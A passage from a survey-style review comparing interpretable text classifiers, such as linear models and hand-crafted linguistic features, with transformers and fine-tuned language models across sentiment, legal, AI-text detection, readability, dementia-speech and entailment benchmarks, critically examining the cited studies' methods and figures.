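The LSTM's scores help separate the effect of pretraining from that of network design, because the LSTM uses word order but only its word vectors are pretrained. On Movie Review, the LSTM scores 5 points more than logistic regression, and RoBERTa scores 8 more than the LSTM. The corresponding gains are 5 and 5 points on SST-2, 3 and 3 on IMDb, and 4 and 10 on TweetEval. On each dataset, at least half of RoBERTa's lead over logistic regression therefore appears only with the pretrained transformer. The true share of pretraining is probably larger, since the LSTM's word vectors already bring in some outside knowledge.

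In the review by Scherp and colleagues, an LSTM with pretrained word vectors does even less well. It reaches 77.3% on Movie Review, against 76.4% for a linear SVM (support vector machine). A linear SVM adds up weighted features, as logistic regression does, but sets the weights by a different rule. The LSTM is less accurate than the SVM on four topic datasets, including by 16 points on a set of medical abstracts. The LSTM results come from another paper, where the model may have been tuned less carefully. Still, an opaque network clearly isn't always more accurate than a simple classifier.

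### More text for the readable classifier

If much of the gap comes from extra text, extra text might also help an interpretable classifier. Wahde, Della Vedova and colleagues (2023) tried this in *An interpretable method for automated classification of spoken transcripts and written text*. They took 13.6 million labelled sentences from American radio transcripts and Wikipedia, and trained classifiers on 9.7 million of them to tell speech from writing. Their own classifier adds up weights for 4.5 million single words and bigrams, with a small correction for sentence length.

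The linear classifier that Wahde and colleagues built with bigrams had an F1 of 0.956, compared with 0.974 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and 0.928 for logistic regression on single words. About two thirds of the improvement over logistic regression came before they added bigrams, from a more inclusive way of splitting text into words and a different training rule. So a standard linear baseline can score noticeably lower than a better linear classifier.

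A difference of less than 0.02 matters here because both classifiers are near the top of the scale. With accuracies of 95.3% and 97.3%, the linear classifier makes about seven errors for every four by DistilBERT. Many of the linear classifier's errors can be predicted from how close its total is to zero. For 55% of the sentences, the total was far enough from zero that at least 99% of the labels were right.

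The task also suits word counts unusually well. "Yeah" is about 190 times as frequent in the transcripts as in Wikipedia, and "relegation" is over 1,200 times as frequent in Wikipedia as in the transcripts. "Relegation" indicates an article about football, which has little to do with whether a sentence was originally spoken or written. Wahde and colleagues warn that quirks of their few sources may have inflated every classifier's scores. Their result is good evidence that a linear classifier can come close to a deep one on a task that depends heavily on vocabulary, but it is little evidence of how the two would compare on short film reviews.

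In *Enhancing glass-box methods for part-of-speech tagging and text classification*, Suvanto (2025) trained a linear n-gram classifier on IMDb film reviews and got 89.5% accuracy. Suvanto then trained a second set of weights on 20 million texts from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, averaged the weights of n-grams that occurred in both sets, and added the n-grams that occurred only in the second. This raised accuracy to 92.5% and still left one weight per n-gram. The best deep network in the comparison reached 96.5%, so the added reviews closed about three points of the seven-point gap. But the method needs a very large labelled collection on a similar subject, while a transformer can learn from any text.

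### Long legal documents

Word counts cover a document of any length, whereas standard BERT processes only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Linear Classifier* how much this limit can matter by training linear SVMs on single-word TF-IDF values from LexGLUE, a benchmark of legal texts that Chalkidis and colleagues published in 2022. Their tuned version uses cross-validation to adjust the cut-off for each label, which helps with rare labels.

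The table gives micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all labels before computing F1, so common labels count most. The plain BERT scores come from Lin and colleagues' own run with the 512-token limit. For the two European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) tasks and the US Supreme Court opinions (SCOTUS), LexGLUE's BERT instead processed each document in up to 64 segments and combined the results.

| Dataset | Average words | Tuned linear | Plain BERT | LexGLUE's BERT |
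|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR (A) | 1,662 | 68.6 | 61.9 | 71.2 |
| ECtHR (B) | 1,662 | 76.1 | 69.8 | 79.7 |
| SCOTUS | 6,860 | 78.9 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| EUR-LEX (EU laws) | 1,204 | 74.7 | 70.8 | 71.4 |
| LEDGAR (contracts) | 113 | 86.2 | 87.0 | 87.6 |
| UNFAIR-ToS (terms of service) | 33 | 95.1 | 95.4 | 95.6 |

On the ECtHR cases, plain BERT scores six or seven points below the linear classifier. BERT outscores the linear classifier when it reads the cases in segments, so plain BERT's deficit here came from the text it had missed. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend always running a linear baseline as a quick check that the network works properly. Their linear baselines took between three seconds and half an hour to train.

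On SCOTUS, missing text is only a small part of the explanation. Segments add about one point, and Longformer, a transformer built for long inputs, scored 72.9. Two versions of BERT pretrained on legal text scored 76.4 and 76.6, still below the linear classifier's 78.9. The labels are broad areas of law, and an opinion of nearly 7,000 words probably contains many terms that identify its area.

The linear classifier's lead on EUR-LEX is less secure. Lin and colleagues trained the linear classifiers on both the training and validation texts, but trained BERT on the training texts alone and used the validation texts to choose its settings. When they retrained plain BERT on both, its score rose to 75.6 on EUR-LEX, just above the linear classifier's, and to 71.4 on SCOTUS, still well below. The close scores on UNFAIR-ToS mean little, because 89% of its texts have no label and almost any classifier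 would do well.

Newer transformers have reduced the length problem; ModernBERT accepts 8,192 tokens, according to Scherp and colleagues. The linear classifiers are not very readable as a whole. The one for EUR-LEX has about 15 million weights, from about 147,000 word features and 100 labels, but a reader can still check a single decision from the words in that document.

### Star ratings and a score for interpretability

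In *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025) gave each classifier an interpretability score and plotted accuracy against it, whereas most benchmarks only divide classifiers into readable and opaque ones. The classifiers predicted the star ratings, from one to five, of Amazon reviews in four product categories. Each category had 2,000 reviews for every rating, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

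VADER, a sentiment word list with hand-written rules, averaged 28% over the four categories. Logistic regression and a neural network, both using the same TF-IDF values, each averaged 51%, so the network's extra flexibility helped almost not at all without better features. BERT averaged 55%, but the comparison is not quite equal because Atrey and colleagues used a public version already adapted to product reviews, while logistic regression learned only from their own smaller sample.

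The interpretability score is harder to defend. A higher score means a less interpretable model:

score = 0.2 × (simplicity + transparency + explainability) + 0.4 × number of parameters

Twenty experts ranked the models on the first three criteria, from 1 (most interpretable) to 5 (least). The formula divides each quantity by its largest value among the models. BERT has 183.7 million parameters, and the next largest model, the neural network, has 67,845. The parameter term therefore adds 0.4 to BERT's score and at most 0.00015 to any other. Although this term carries 40% of the weight, in practice it only separates BERT from the other models. Atrey and colleagues also give a strange count of three parameters for logistic regression, since a five-class model needs a set of weights for every word.

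Atrey and colleagues then add a score for the features, which they assigned by hand: 0.25 for word counts, 0.50 for TF-IDF and 0.75 for word vectors. Moving from word counts to TF-IDF only multiplies each count by a known constant, yet it adds 0.25 to the score, more than logistic regression itself does at 0.22. A neural network on TF-IDF values scores 1.07 and BERT scores 1.00, which would make BERT the more interpretable of the two. They report that accuracy rises weakly with the score, with many exceptions. The accuracies are useful, but the trend shouldn't serve as a measure of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability because it depends on the hand-assigned values.

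### What large language models change

RoBERTa dates from 2019, so the gap to the best opaque classifier may have grown since. Cunha and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning five open language models, of roughly seven or eight billion parameters, on each of 22 datasets. The table shows macro-F1 for eight of the datasets.

| Dataset | Average words | Linear SVM | RoBERTa | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
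| 20 Newsgroups | 96 | 89.8 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| Web of Science (small) | 201 | 91.2 | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| AG News | 37 | 91.8 | 94.2 | 95.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 132 | 94.8 | 97.9 | 99.4 |
| OHSUMED (medical abstracts) | 154 | 72.9 | 77.8 | 83.1 |
| Movie Review | 21 | 75.9 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| SST-2 | 19 | 78.9 | 93.2 | 96.5 |
| TREC (questions) | 10 | 68.8 | 95.5 | 96.1 |

Across all 22 datasets, the linear SVM averages 74.8, RoBERTa 82.8 and Llama 3.1 86.1. The abstract reports an average advantage of 7.1% for language models over traditional methods, but in the detailed results Llama 3.1 leads the SVM by about 11 points.

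Llama 3.1's lead over the SVM depends heavily on text length. It averages 16 points on the ten datasets with fewer than 40 words per text and 7.5 on the other twelve. Most of the short texts express opinions and most of the long ones have topic labels, so the effects of length and task are hard to separate. Yelp reviews and SST-2 allow a comparison on the same task, which is to classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The lead is under 5 points on Yelp reviews and nearly 18 on SST-2, where each text is a single sentence. A long review usually repeats its verdict in several ways, so the SVM's sum can still give the right label despite one misleading phrase.

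More labelled data doesn't reliably close the gap. It is still almost 13 points on a larger Yelp dataset, with 335,000 reviews and six classes, and 4 points on AG News, with 128,000 texts. Theory suggested that readable models would have an advantage with small samples, though less clearly against pretrained networks. Reusens and colleagues report that F1 tended to fall as classifiers became more complex on their eight datasets with fewer than 10,000 texts, and they recommend simpler methods there. But RoBERTa collapsed on three of the eight. On the other five, it led logistic regression by almost 6 points on average, and it ranked slightly higher over all eight even with the collapses.

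In topic classification, the earlier near tie holds on only some datasets. The SVM still comes within a point of Llama 3.1 on 20 Newsgroups and the small Web of Science set. But on three collections of books and computer science papers, RoBERTa led the SVM by about 2 points, and Llama 3.1 now leads it by about 9.

Prompted models, which learn the task from instructions and at most a few examples, do best on sentiment. According to Scherp and colleagues, GPT-3.5 with 16 examples per class classified 89% of the Movie Review sentences correctly, 13 points more than a linear SVM. On Reuters news stories in eight topics, its accuracy was 92%, compared with 97% for the SVM. A more elaborate method, which used a fine-tuned RoBERTa to pick the examples and a vote over several GPT-3.5 runs to pick the label, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the Reuters stories to 99%.

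The same split appears in other languages. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports that most prompted models match or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like network on sentiment, but most do worse than it on topic and genre. It attributes the difference to the topic and genre labels, which follow specific guidelines that a model learns better from labelled examples. Linear classifiers should benefit too, since they learn such guidelines from thousands of examples.

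Detecting offensive language seems to resemble topic classification in this respect. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025), a linear classifier on single words averaged 79% on offensive posts, about the same as a prompted GPT-4o-mini (78%) and Llama 3.1 (79%), while a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 88%. On Amazon reviews, the linear classifier scored only 57%, and the other three scored between 73% and 75%.

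*Baszta* (2026), a study of a safety filter for Polish text, found a macro-F1 of 0.87 for logistic regression on words and word fragments and 0.91 for a fine-tuned Polish transformer. On texts from another source, the scores dropped to 0.46 and 0.50. Both drops were about ten times as large as the difference between the two classifiers.

Some systems combine the two approaches. *Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning* (2025) uses TF-IDF and logistic regression to shortlist likely labels for a language model's prompt. It notes that this classifier beat several BERT-type models in an earlier study, but that simple classifiers perform worse when examples are few or some classes are rare.

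The language models in these comparisons are small or date from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models may have widened the gap on short opinions, although disagreement over the labels limits how high any score can go.

### Unequal effort and leaked test texts

Scherp and colleagues collected published results for the same BERT model on the same datasets and found differences of up to 13 points. On medical abstracts, BERT's accuracy ranged from 60% to 74%. In one paper, BERT scored lower than Scherp and colleagues' own linear SVM on all four datasets that the two studies shared. Scherp and colleagues suspect that the paper used a badly chosen learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network. Someone who read only that paper could think that BERT had no advantage over word counts.

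A benchmark's setup can also put linear classifiers at a disadvantage. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026), on Turkish reviews, limits its linear classifiers to 5,000 TF-IDF features, although Turkish endings give each word many forms. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) tunes its TF-IDF classifiers carefully but fits them on only 12,800 of the 16,000 training reports. For prompted models, results depend on the wording of the prompt. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) gives its language models the category names and some examples but no definitions, and cautions that its results describe those prompts rather than what the models can do.

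Data preparation can matter more than the choice of classifier. On 20 Newsgroups, Reusens and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.66 for a linear classifier, Lin and colleagues report 0.85, and Cunha and colleagues report 0.90. Lin and colleagues tested on later posts than they trained on, while Cunha and colleagues used cross-validation, which may put posts from the same discussion in both the training and test sets. Scores from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable, even when the datasets have the same name.

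The way texts are collected can also make a task too easy. In the Sarcasm News Headlines dataset, all the sarcastic headlines come from The Onion and all the others from HuffPost, so a classifier can succeed by recognising the publication. Logistic regression scores 0.91 there but only 0.55 on iSarcasm, where writers marked which of their own texts were sarcastic. When simple and deep classifiers score almost the same on a dataset like Sarcasm News Headlines, it may only be because both learned the same shortcut.

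Leaked test texts would instead exaggerate the gap. Suvanto points out that the pretraining data of large language models may have included the test texts, possibly with their labels. The film review datasets have been public for more than a decade, and a linear classifier that learns only from the training set can't benefit from such a leak. But leaks can't explain the whole gap. BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, which are unlikely to contain many of the test reviews, and it still beat the linear SVM on the Movie Review sentences by about ten points in Scherp and colleagues' own runs.

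## Studies of hand-crafted linguistic features

The interpretable classifiers in the benchmarks mostly weighted words, which suits tasks where a text's subject decides its label. How someone writes or speaks matters more for tasks such as telling human from AI writing, grading how hard a sentence is to read, and finding signs of dementia in speech. For these, researchers compute measures that linguists already use, such as vocabulary variety or clauses per sentence. A classifier with a few hundred such features has far fewer weights to read than one that weights 100,000 words.

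### Detecting AI-written text

El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, trained a linear SVM on 284 features in eleven groups. The features include the share of each part of speech, the types of grammatical link between words, and scores from emotion word lists. The human texts came from ten sources, such as news stories and Yelp reviews. Thirty language models generated the AI texts by continuing the first 30 words of a human text.

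Three of the features measure lexical richness. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number, which is 8/10 = 0.8 for the review "The plot is thin, but the film is never dull". Lexical density is the share of words that are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs, which is 0.5 for this review if "is" counts as an auxiliary. The third feature counts the words in a text that occur nowhere else in the same data split (the training, validation or test set).

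The table gives macro-F1 on familiar and new texts. The familiar texts come from the same sources and language models as the training texts. The new texts come from four other sources and from GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which supplied no training texts. The comparison includes Longformer, a transformer, and FastText, a simple classifier that here uses word bigrams.

| Classifier | Familiar texts | New texts |
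|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 90.7 | 70.3 |
| FastText | 74.1 | 60.5 |
| SVM, all 284 features | 83.2 | 81.1 |
| SVM without lexical richness | 68.9 | 57.5 |
| SVM with lexical richness only | 78.0 | 89.4 |

On familiar texts, Longformer scores 7.5 points higher than the full SVM. Removing the three lexical-richness features lowers the SVM's score by 14.3 points, while removing any other group lowers it by at most 1.5. On new texts, the SVM scores eight points higher with those three features alone than with all 284.

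The reason is probably that many of the features depend on the kind of text as well as its author. Suppose the SVM has learned that present-tense verbs suggest AI writing, and adds 0.5 to a text's total for each percentage point of them. If texts from a new source use ten points more present tense than the training texts, their totals rise by 5, whoever wrote them. With dozens of such features, these shifts can outweigh the difference between human and AI writing. Chance patterns in the training data are an unlikely reason, because the SVM learned only 284 weights from about 343,000 texts.

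The results for individual sources fit this explanation. On CNN news, which resembles some of the training texts, the full SVM scored 98 for GPT-4 and 99 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the conversational texts of DialogSum, it scored only 49 and 44. Dropping the features for word forms, such as tense and number, improved detection on these texts.

Using fewer features did not help in every test, however. When El Attar and colleagues kept the ten sources but held out a whole family of language models, removing the lexical richness features lowered the score for every family, by 3 to 18 points. Removing any other group of features left the score about the same or slightly lower. A small feature set therefore seems to help only when the texts come from a new source, and the evidence for that comes from one collection of four sources.

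The lexical-richness features also have problems. One feature counts the words in a text that occur nowhere else in the split, so a teacher with a single suspicious essay can't compute it. The count also depends on how many texts the split contains, so its values in a small test set are not comparable with those in training. The type-token ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer and common words recur, so it may partly measure length. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, matched the lengths of human and AI answers to within 20% because simple detectors would otherwise have used the difference.

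The SVM's 11-point lead over Longformer on new texts calls for similar caution. Macro-F1 depends on where a classifier puts the cut-off between "human" and "AI", whereas AUROC (the same measure as AUC) depends only on how well it ranks the texts. On new texts, Longformer's AUROC is 0.892 and the SVM's is 0.883, so Longformer ranked the texts slightly better but had its cut-off in the wrong place. The original benchmark study readjusted that cut-off for new texts, while El Attar and colleagues kept the default. Still, someone without labelled examples from a new source can't easily readjust it, so the SVM's advantage could matter in practice.

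Other neural detectors have the same weakness. In *Detecting the Machine*, RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.9994 when the training and test texts came from the same dataset, but every type of detector lost 5 to 30 points of AUROC when they came from different datasets. When tested on a different dataset, the transformer DeBERTa had an AUROC of 0.876 but an accuracy of only 57%.

Hand-crafted features can come close to deep networks on texts similar to the training data. *A Lightweight Approach to Detection of AI-Generated Texts Using Stylometric Features* (2025) reports 97% accuracy, compared with published figures of 97% to 99% for several transformer detectors on other data. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports an F1 of 97.3 on a public benchmark, but warns that such scores poorly predict performance on new data.

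Not all of these feature-based detectors are interpretable, though. The 97% comes from a small convolutional network, which mixes the features in hidden layers. *Detecting the Machine* calls its own feature-based detector, which matched the transformers on familiar texts, "fully interpretable", but that detector uses boosting, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. One of its most useful features is how much perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, varies between sentences. Computing perplexity requires an opaque network.

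### Grading how hard a sentence is to read

Readability seems an ideal task for hand-crafted features, since teachers and publishers have used formulas based on word and sentence length for decades. *Analyzing Traditional and Neural Approaches to Multilingual Readability Assessment* (Wong and Tanner, 2026) compared hand-crafted features with transformers on 9,685 sentences in five languages. Human raters had placed each sentence on the six-level European scale for language learners, from A1 (easiest) to C2 (hardest).

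Wong and Tanner started with 211 features for English and 141 for each of the other languages. They grouped strongly correlated features and kept one from each group, which left 59 for English and between 32 and 35 for the others. This makes the weights easier to interpret, because weight is no longer split among near-duplicates. In the table, kappa measures agreement with the raters and penalises each error by the square of its distance in levels. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The transformer is the more accurate of the two models that Wong and Tanner trained for each language.

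| Language | SVM accuracy | Random forest accuracy | Transformer accuracy | SVM kappa | Transformer kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45% | 51% | 60% | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Arabic | 44% | 50% | 64% | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| French | 40% | 46% | 53% | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Hindi | 44% | 45% | 54% | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Russian | 42% | 44% | 56% | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The transformer is 10 to 20 points more accurate than the linear SVM. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, narrows this gap in English, Arabic and French, but it is harder to interpret than the SVM. All the classifiers have low accuracy, partly because the raters' judgements are subjective. The kappas are higher because many errors are off by only one level. Wong and Tanner trained each transformer only once, so small differences between transformers are unreliable.

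They then asked whether the transformers use the same properties as the feature-based classifiers. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), has three steps:

- Take the 100 sentences with the highest value of a feature, such as the number of characters, and 100 random sentences.
- Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their vectors in one layer of the transformer. Its weights define a direction in that layer, here roughly "more characters".
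- Move the vectors of test sentences slightly in that direction, and record how often the probability of a given level rises.

In four of the five languages, at least one transformer behaved like the feature-based classifiers. Moving towards longer sentences, longer words or more adjectives made C2 more likely and A1 less likely. The pattern held only in some layers, such as the first six in English BERT and layers 4 to 6 in the Russian model. Wong and Tanner looked for these ranges of layers after computing the results.

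In Arabic, the linear classifiers separated the sets with 90% to 98% accuracy, so the vectors contained the information needed to distinguish them. But moving along the classifiers' directions had no consistent effect on the predicted level. Wong and Tanner suggest that Arabic word formation, which fits vowel patterns into consonant roots, weakens the link between simple counts and difficulty.

They conclude that the transformers' better performance rests on linguistic properties that researchers already trust. The evidence supports only part of this. It shows that sentence length and similar properties influence the transformers, but if those properties fully explained the better performance, the feature-based classifiers should have come closer to matching it. Long sentences also tend to contain rarer words and more complex ideas, so the direction for "more characters" may reflect many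 other properties. Arabic has the widest gap between SVM and transformer, and it is also the language where the directions had no consistent effect. Perhaps the Arabic transformers rely mostly on something that the features do not measure.

The study also includes a readable weight that misleads. A high type-token ratio pushed predictions towards easier levels in all five languages. This was an effect of length, since short sentences rarely repeat a word, and does not mean that a varied vocabulary makes a sentence easier. In Arabic, Hindi and Russian, a version of the measure that corrects for length pushed predictions towards harder levels.

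### Signs of dementia in speech

Clinical data is scarce, so the advantage of readable models on small samples might appear here. Zolnour, Azadmaleki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMCARE*, used transcripts of 237 people describing a drawing of a kitchen where a boy steals cookies. About half had a diagnosis of cognitive impairment. The team computed 110 features, covering vocabulary richness, parts of speech, repetitions, filler words and psychological word categories. They compared these features with BERT and with a combination of the two, and trained each system five times.

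| System | Validation F1 (50 people) | Test F1 (71 people) | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 features | 81.2 | 66.2 | 74.7 |
| BERT | 79.0 | 82.8 | 90.0 |
| Both | 78.2 | 83.3 | 89.5 |

The features scored higher than BERT on the validation set but almost 17 points lower on the test set. The two sets had only 50 and 71 people, and such a large reversal between them shows that a single test of this size is weak evidence of which method is more accurate. Zolnour and colleagues also seem to have chosen BERT from ten transformers by its test score, which would inflate its result. But that choice would not easily explain why the features scored 15 points lower on the test set than on the validation set.

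Zolnour and colleagues also did not test an interpretable classifier. They fed the 110 features into a small neural network with 64 hidden units, which has thousands of weights to fit from 116 training transcripts. A logistic regression would have needed only 111 weights and might have generalized better to new speakers. BERT did best when the team trained only the final classification layers and kept its pretrained weights fixed. This supports the earlier point that pretraining can remove much of the small-sample advantage of simple models.

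### How missing words disturb the features

Speech transcripts often contain errors, which can make the features computed from them unreliable. In *Lexical Features Are More Vulnerable, Syntactic Features Have More Predictive Power*, Novikova, Balagopalan and colleagues (2019) imitated one kind of error by randomly deleting 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the words in each text. The texts were descriptions of the same kitchen drawing, transcripts of recordings of people with and without aphasia (a language disorder caused by brain damage), and 500 film reviews. They then measured how much the average lexical and syntactic feature changed, in standard deviations of the unaltered texts.

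| Texts | Lexical, 20% deleted | Syntactic, 20% deleted | Lexical, 80% deleted | Syntactic, 80% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture descriptions | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.85 | 1.31 |
| Aphasia recordings | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Film reviews | 0.29 | 0.13 | 1.61 | 0.31 |

Lexical features usually changed more than syntactic ones. For example, deleting "dish" and "her" from "She's holding the dish cloth in her right hand" changes most of the three-word sequences, but the sentence still has one clause and one verb. But when the aphasia recordings were lightly damaged, the syntactic features changed slightly more.

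The second half of the title is less secure. Novikova and colleagues fitted an equation that explains the fall in F1 by the two shifts:

change in F1 = α × syntactic shift + β × lexical shift

They found that α was 1.8 to 7.2 times as large as β, depending on the dataset and classifier, and concluded that syntactic features have more predictive power. But both shifts mostly grow together as more words are deleted, so four levels of deletion give little basis for separating their effects. The group that shifts less also needs a larger coefficient to account for the same loss. For the neural network on film reviews, α is 5.22 times β. At 80% deletion, the syntactic part of the equation is 5.22 × 0.31 = 1.62 in units of β and the lexical part is 1.61, so the two groups share the loss almost equally.

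They also ranked all features by how clearly each one differed between the classes, and lexical features took most of the top places. Removing a group of features and retraining the classifier is a more direct test of what the group contributes. In the detection of AI-written text, 47 features for grammatical links contributed only 0.2 points on familiar texts. The result could differ for speech disorders, which often affect grammar.

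A writer trying to avoid detection could ask a language model for a more varied vocabulary, which might weaken the three features that detected AI text best. El Attar and colleagues leave open whether it would.

### When the features come from word vectors

Some feature sets gain accuracy by including numbers that look interpretable but aren't. *LinguaSynth* (Zhang and Mo, 2025) uses logistic regression to classify posts from 20 Newsgroups by topic. It adds part-of-speech counts, named-entity counts and two kinds of vector to TF-IDF features. One is the average of the pretrained GloVe vectors for the words in a post, and the other is a single vector that Doc2Vec learns for the whole post.

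| Features | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 82.2% |
| TF-IDF + parts of speech + entities | 82.0% |
| TF-IDF + GloVe + Doc2Vec | 84.5% |
| TF-IDF + GloVe + Doc2Vec + part-of-speech pairs | 84.9% |
| All of these + part-of-speech counts + entities | 84.8% |

The best version gains 2.7 points over TF-IDF. Zhang and Mo give the gain as 3.32%, which is relative to the TF-IDF score. Nearly all of the gain comes from the vectors. The grammatical and entity features lowered accuracy slightly when added to TF-IDF alone, and the part-of-speech pairs raised accuracy from 84.5% to 84.9%, a difference of only about 30 of the 7,532 test posts.

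Zhang and Mo call the whole model fully interpretable because logistic regression gives every feature a weight. The arithmetic is interpretable, but a reader can't learn anything from a weight on the 57th number of a GloVe vector. Even the part-of-speech features are each a mixture of many pairs after compression, so the model is no longer decomposable in Lipton's terms. The readable part of the model performs no better than TF-IDF alone.

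Zhang and Mo did not train a neural network, so their results can't support the claim that deep networks are unnecessary. Tuning a plain word-based classifier better may improve results as much as the vectors do, since the linear SVM of Lin and colleagues scored about as well on the same newsgroups.

*Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo, 2026) addresses interpretability more directly. Textual entailment means deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither (the neutral class). "A blonde woman is walking" entails "A person is walking", for example. The paper's classifier, SLITE, is a logistic regression on 17 features. Eight of them depend on relations in ConceptNet, a public graph of word knowledge, where "person" is a more general term than "woman". One of the eight falls to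 zero if anything in the second sentence is the opposite of something in the first.

The other nine features come from word vectors. One measures the entropy, or spread, of the similarities between the words of the two sentences after removing the words that have an equivalent. A person can see this feature's weight but would struggle to say what a value of 2.4 means for a particular pair of sentences.

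On SICK, a dataset of simple sentence pairs, SLITE correctly classifies 96% of the pairs that are either entailment or contradiction, compared with a published 98% for RoBERTa, so it makes about twice as many errors. With the neutral class included, SLITE's accuracy falls to 83%. On pairs whose labels a later re-annotation left unchanged, SLITE scored 85.9% across all three classes and BERT scored 88.7%.

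Without the nine vector features, the readable features are almost as accurate on two classes, where accuracy drops only from 95.8% to 95.5%. On three classes it drops from 82.8% to 79.6%. The two-class task is also easy, since a single feature that compares the words of the two sentences and checks for opposites and negation reaches 94% by itself.

SLITE's errors can at least be traced. For example, it predicted with 99.5% confidence that a woman "putting away an instrument" entails a woman "playing an instrument", because "instrument" and "playing" are closely related in ConceptNet. SLITE also adapted better than BERT when the labelling rules changed. After training on the revised labels, it scored 50.8% on the pairs whose labels had changed, which is still poor, compared with 29.4% for BERT.

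### Adding features to a transformer

If hand-crafted features measure something that a transformer misses, a hybrid of the two should be more accurate than either. In the dementia study, Zolnour and colleagues combined the outputs of BERT and the feature network in a weighted sum. F1 rose by only 0.6 points, and AUC fell by 0.6. With 71 people, one more correct label would raise F1 by more than that. The standard deviation over five training runs was also larger, at 3.6 points for BERT and 2.2 for the hybrid. The abstract's claim that the hybrid outperformed the transformer therefore has little support.

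Features seem more likely to help when there are few labelled texts or the test texts come from a new source. Wong and Tanner report that earlier readability studies often found strong results for hybrids in these conditions. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) found that linguistic features can improve a transformer's detection of AI text on new datasets. However, it warns that the features may also make it harder to detect the output of many different language models without mislabelling human writing as AI-generated.

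A hybrid can also apply its interpretable component first. MonaLog, an older rule-based system for entailment, searches for a logical proof and labels a pair "neutral" if it finds none. Passing those neutral pairs to BERT raised accuracy on a corrected version of SICK from 81.7% to 86.0%. When Torres-Moreno and colleagues did the same with SLITE, accuracy changed by +0.5, −0.5 and +0.3 points on three versions of the dataset. SLITE had less to gain, probably because it learns the neutral class from examples, whereas MonaLog assigns it to every pair it can't prove.

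The two designs differ in how much of each a person can interpret. In the MonaLog hybrid, every pair that the rules decide has an explicit proof, and only the remaining pairs depend on BERT. In a weighted sum, BERT affects every prediction. A person could see how much the features and BERT each contributed to the total, but not why BERT contributed that amount. Even if the feature part were linear, its weights would be hard to interpret because they would reflect only what the features add to BERT. For instance, if BERT already responds to sentence length, the weight for sentence length could be close to zero even though length strongly affects the prediction.

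## Experiments on how much accuracy attention adds

Attention layers seemed to make a network both more accurate and easier to inspect, whereas hybrids with BERT leave BERT's share of each prediction unexplained. Researchers have to train the same network with and without the attention layer to find out how much accuracy it adds. Comparing an attention network with a less accurate but readable classifier can't show this, because the two usually differ in other ways too, such as their word vectors and their use of word order.

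### Weighting words, then sentences

The best-known attention design for documents is the hierarchical attention network, or HAN, which Yang, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (2016). It labels a review in four steps:

- A bidirectional recurrent network processes one sentence and computes a vector hₜ for each word in its context.
- Attention pooling combines these vectors into one vector for the sentence. The score of each word is q·tanh(Whₜ + b), where the query q is a learned vector that stays the same for every text.
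- A second recurrent network processes the sentence vectors in order, and a second attention layer, with its own query, weights them and adds them up.
- A final layer predicts the label from the resulting document vector.

A word's attention weight depends on its context. In Yelp reviews, "good" tended to get low weights in one-star reviews and higher weights in reviews with more stars, and "bad" showed the opposite pattern. However, the pictures of these weights exaggerate the importance of low-weight sentences. Yang and colleagues shade each word by its weight times the square root of its sentence's weight, so that words in unimportant sentences stay visible. Words in a sentence with a weight of 0.04 are therefore shaded as if the weight were 0.2, five times its real value.

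Yang and colleagues also trained a version that averages the vectors at both levels, giving equal weight to every word in a sentence and every sentence in a document. The table shows accuracy on their six datasets, next to the best published result they list for a linear classifier on word features.

| Dataset | Linear classifier | Hierarchy with averaging | Hierarchy with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
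| Yelp 2013 | 59.8 | 67.0 | 68.2 |
| Yelp 2014 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 70.5 |
| Yelp 2015 | 62.4 | 69.9 | 71.0 |
| IMDb (ten ratings) | 40.9 | 47.8 | 49.4 |
| Yahoo Answers (topics) | 71.0 | 75.2 | 75.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 55.3 | 62.9 | 63.6 |

Yang and colleagues' HAN beats the linear classifiers by 5 to 9 points, but attention accounts for only 0.6 to 1.6 of those points, or 8% to 19% of the lead. The gain from attention is probably real, since the test sets contain tens of thousands of texts or more.

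HAN's lead is also smaller over a better linear classifier. FastText averages the vectors of a text's words and feeds the result to a linear layer. *iCapsNets* (Wang, Hu and Ji, 2020) lists published FastText accuracies of 72.3% on the Yahoo data and 60.2% on the Amazon data. HAN's lead over FastText is about 3.5 points on both, instead of 4.8 and 8.3.

Wang and colleagues call FastText uninterpretable because the averaging hides which words matter. This seems wrong. If e₁ to eₙ are the word vectors and w holds the linear layer's weights for one class, then

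w·(e₁ + … + eₙ)/n = (w·e₁ + … + w·eₙ)/n

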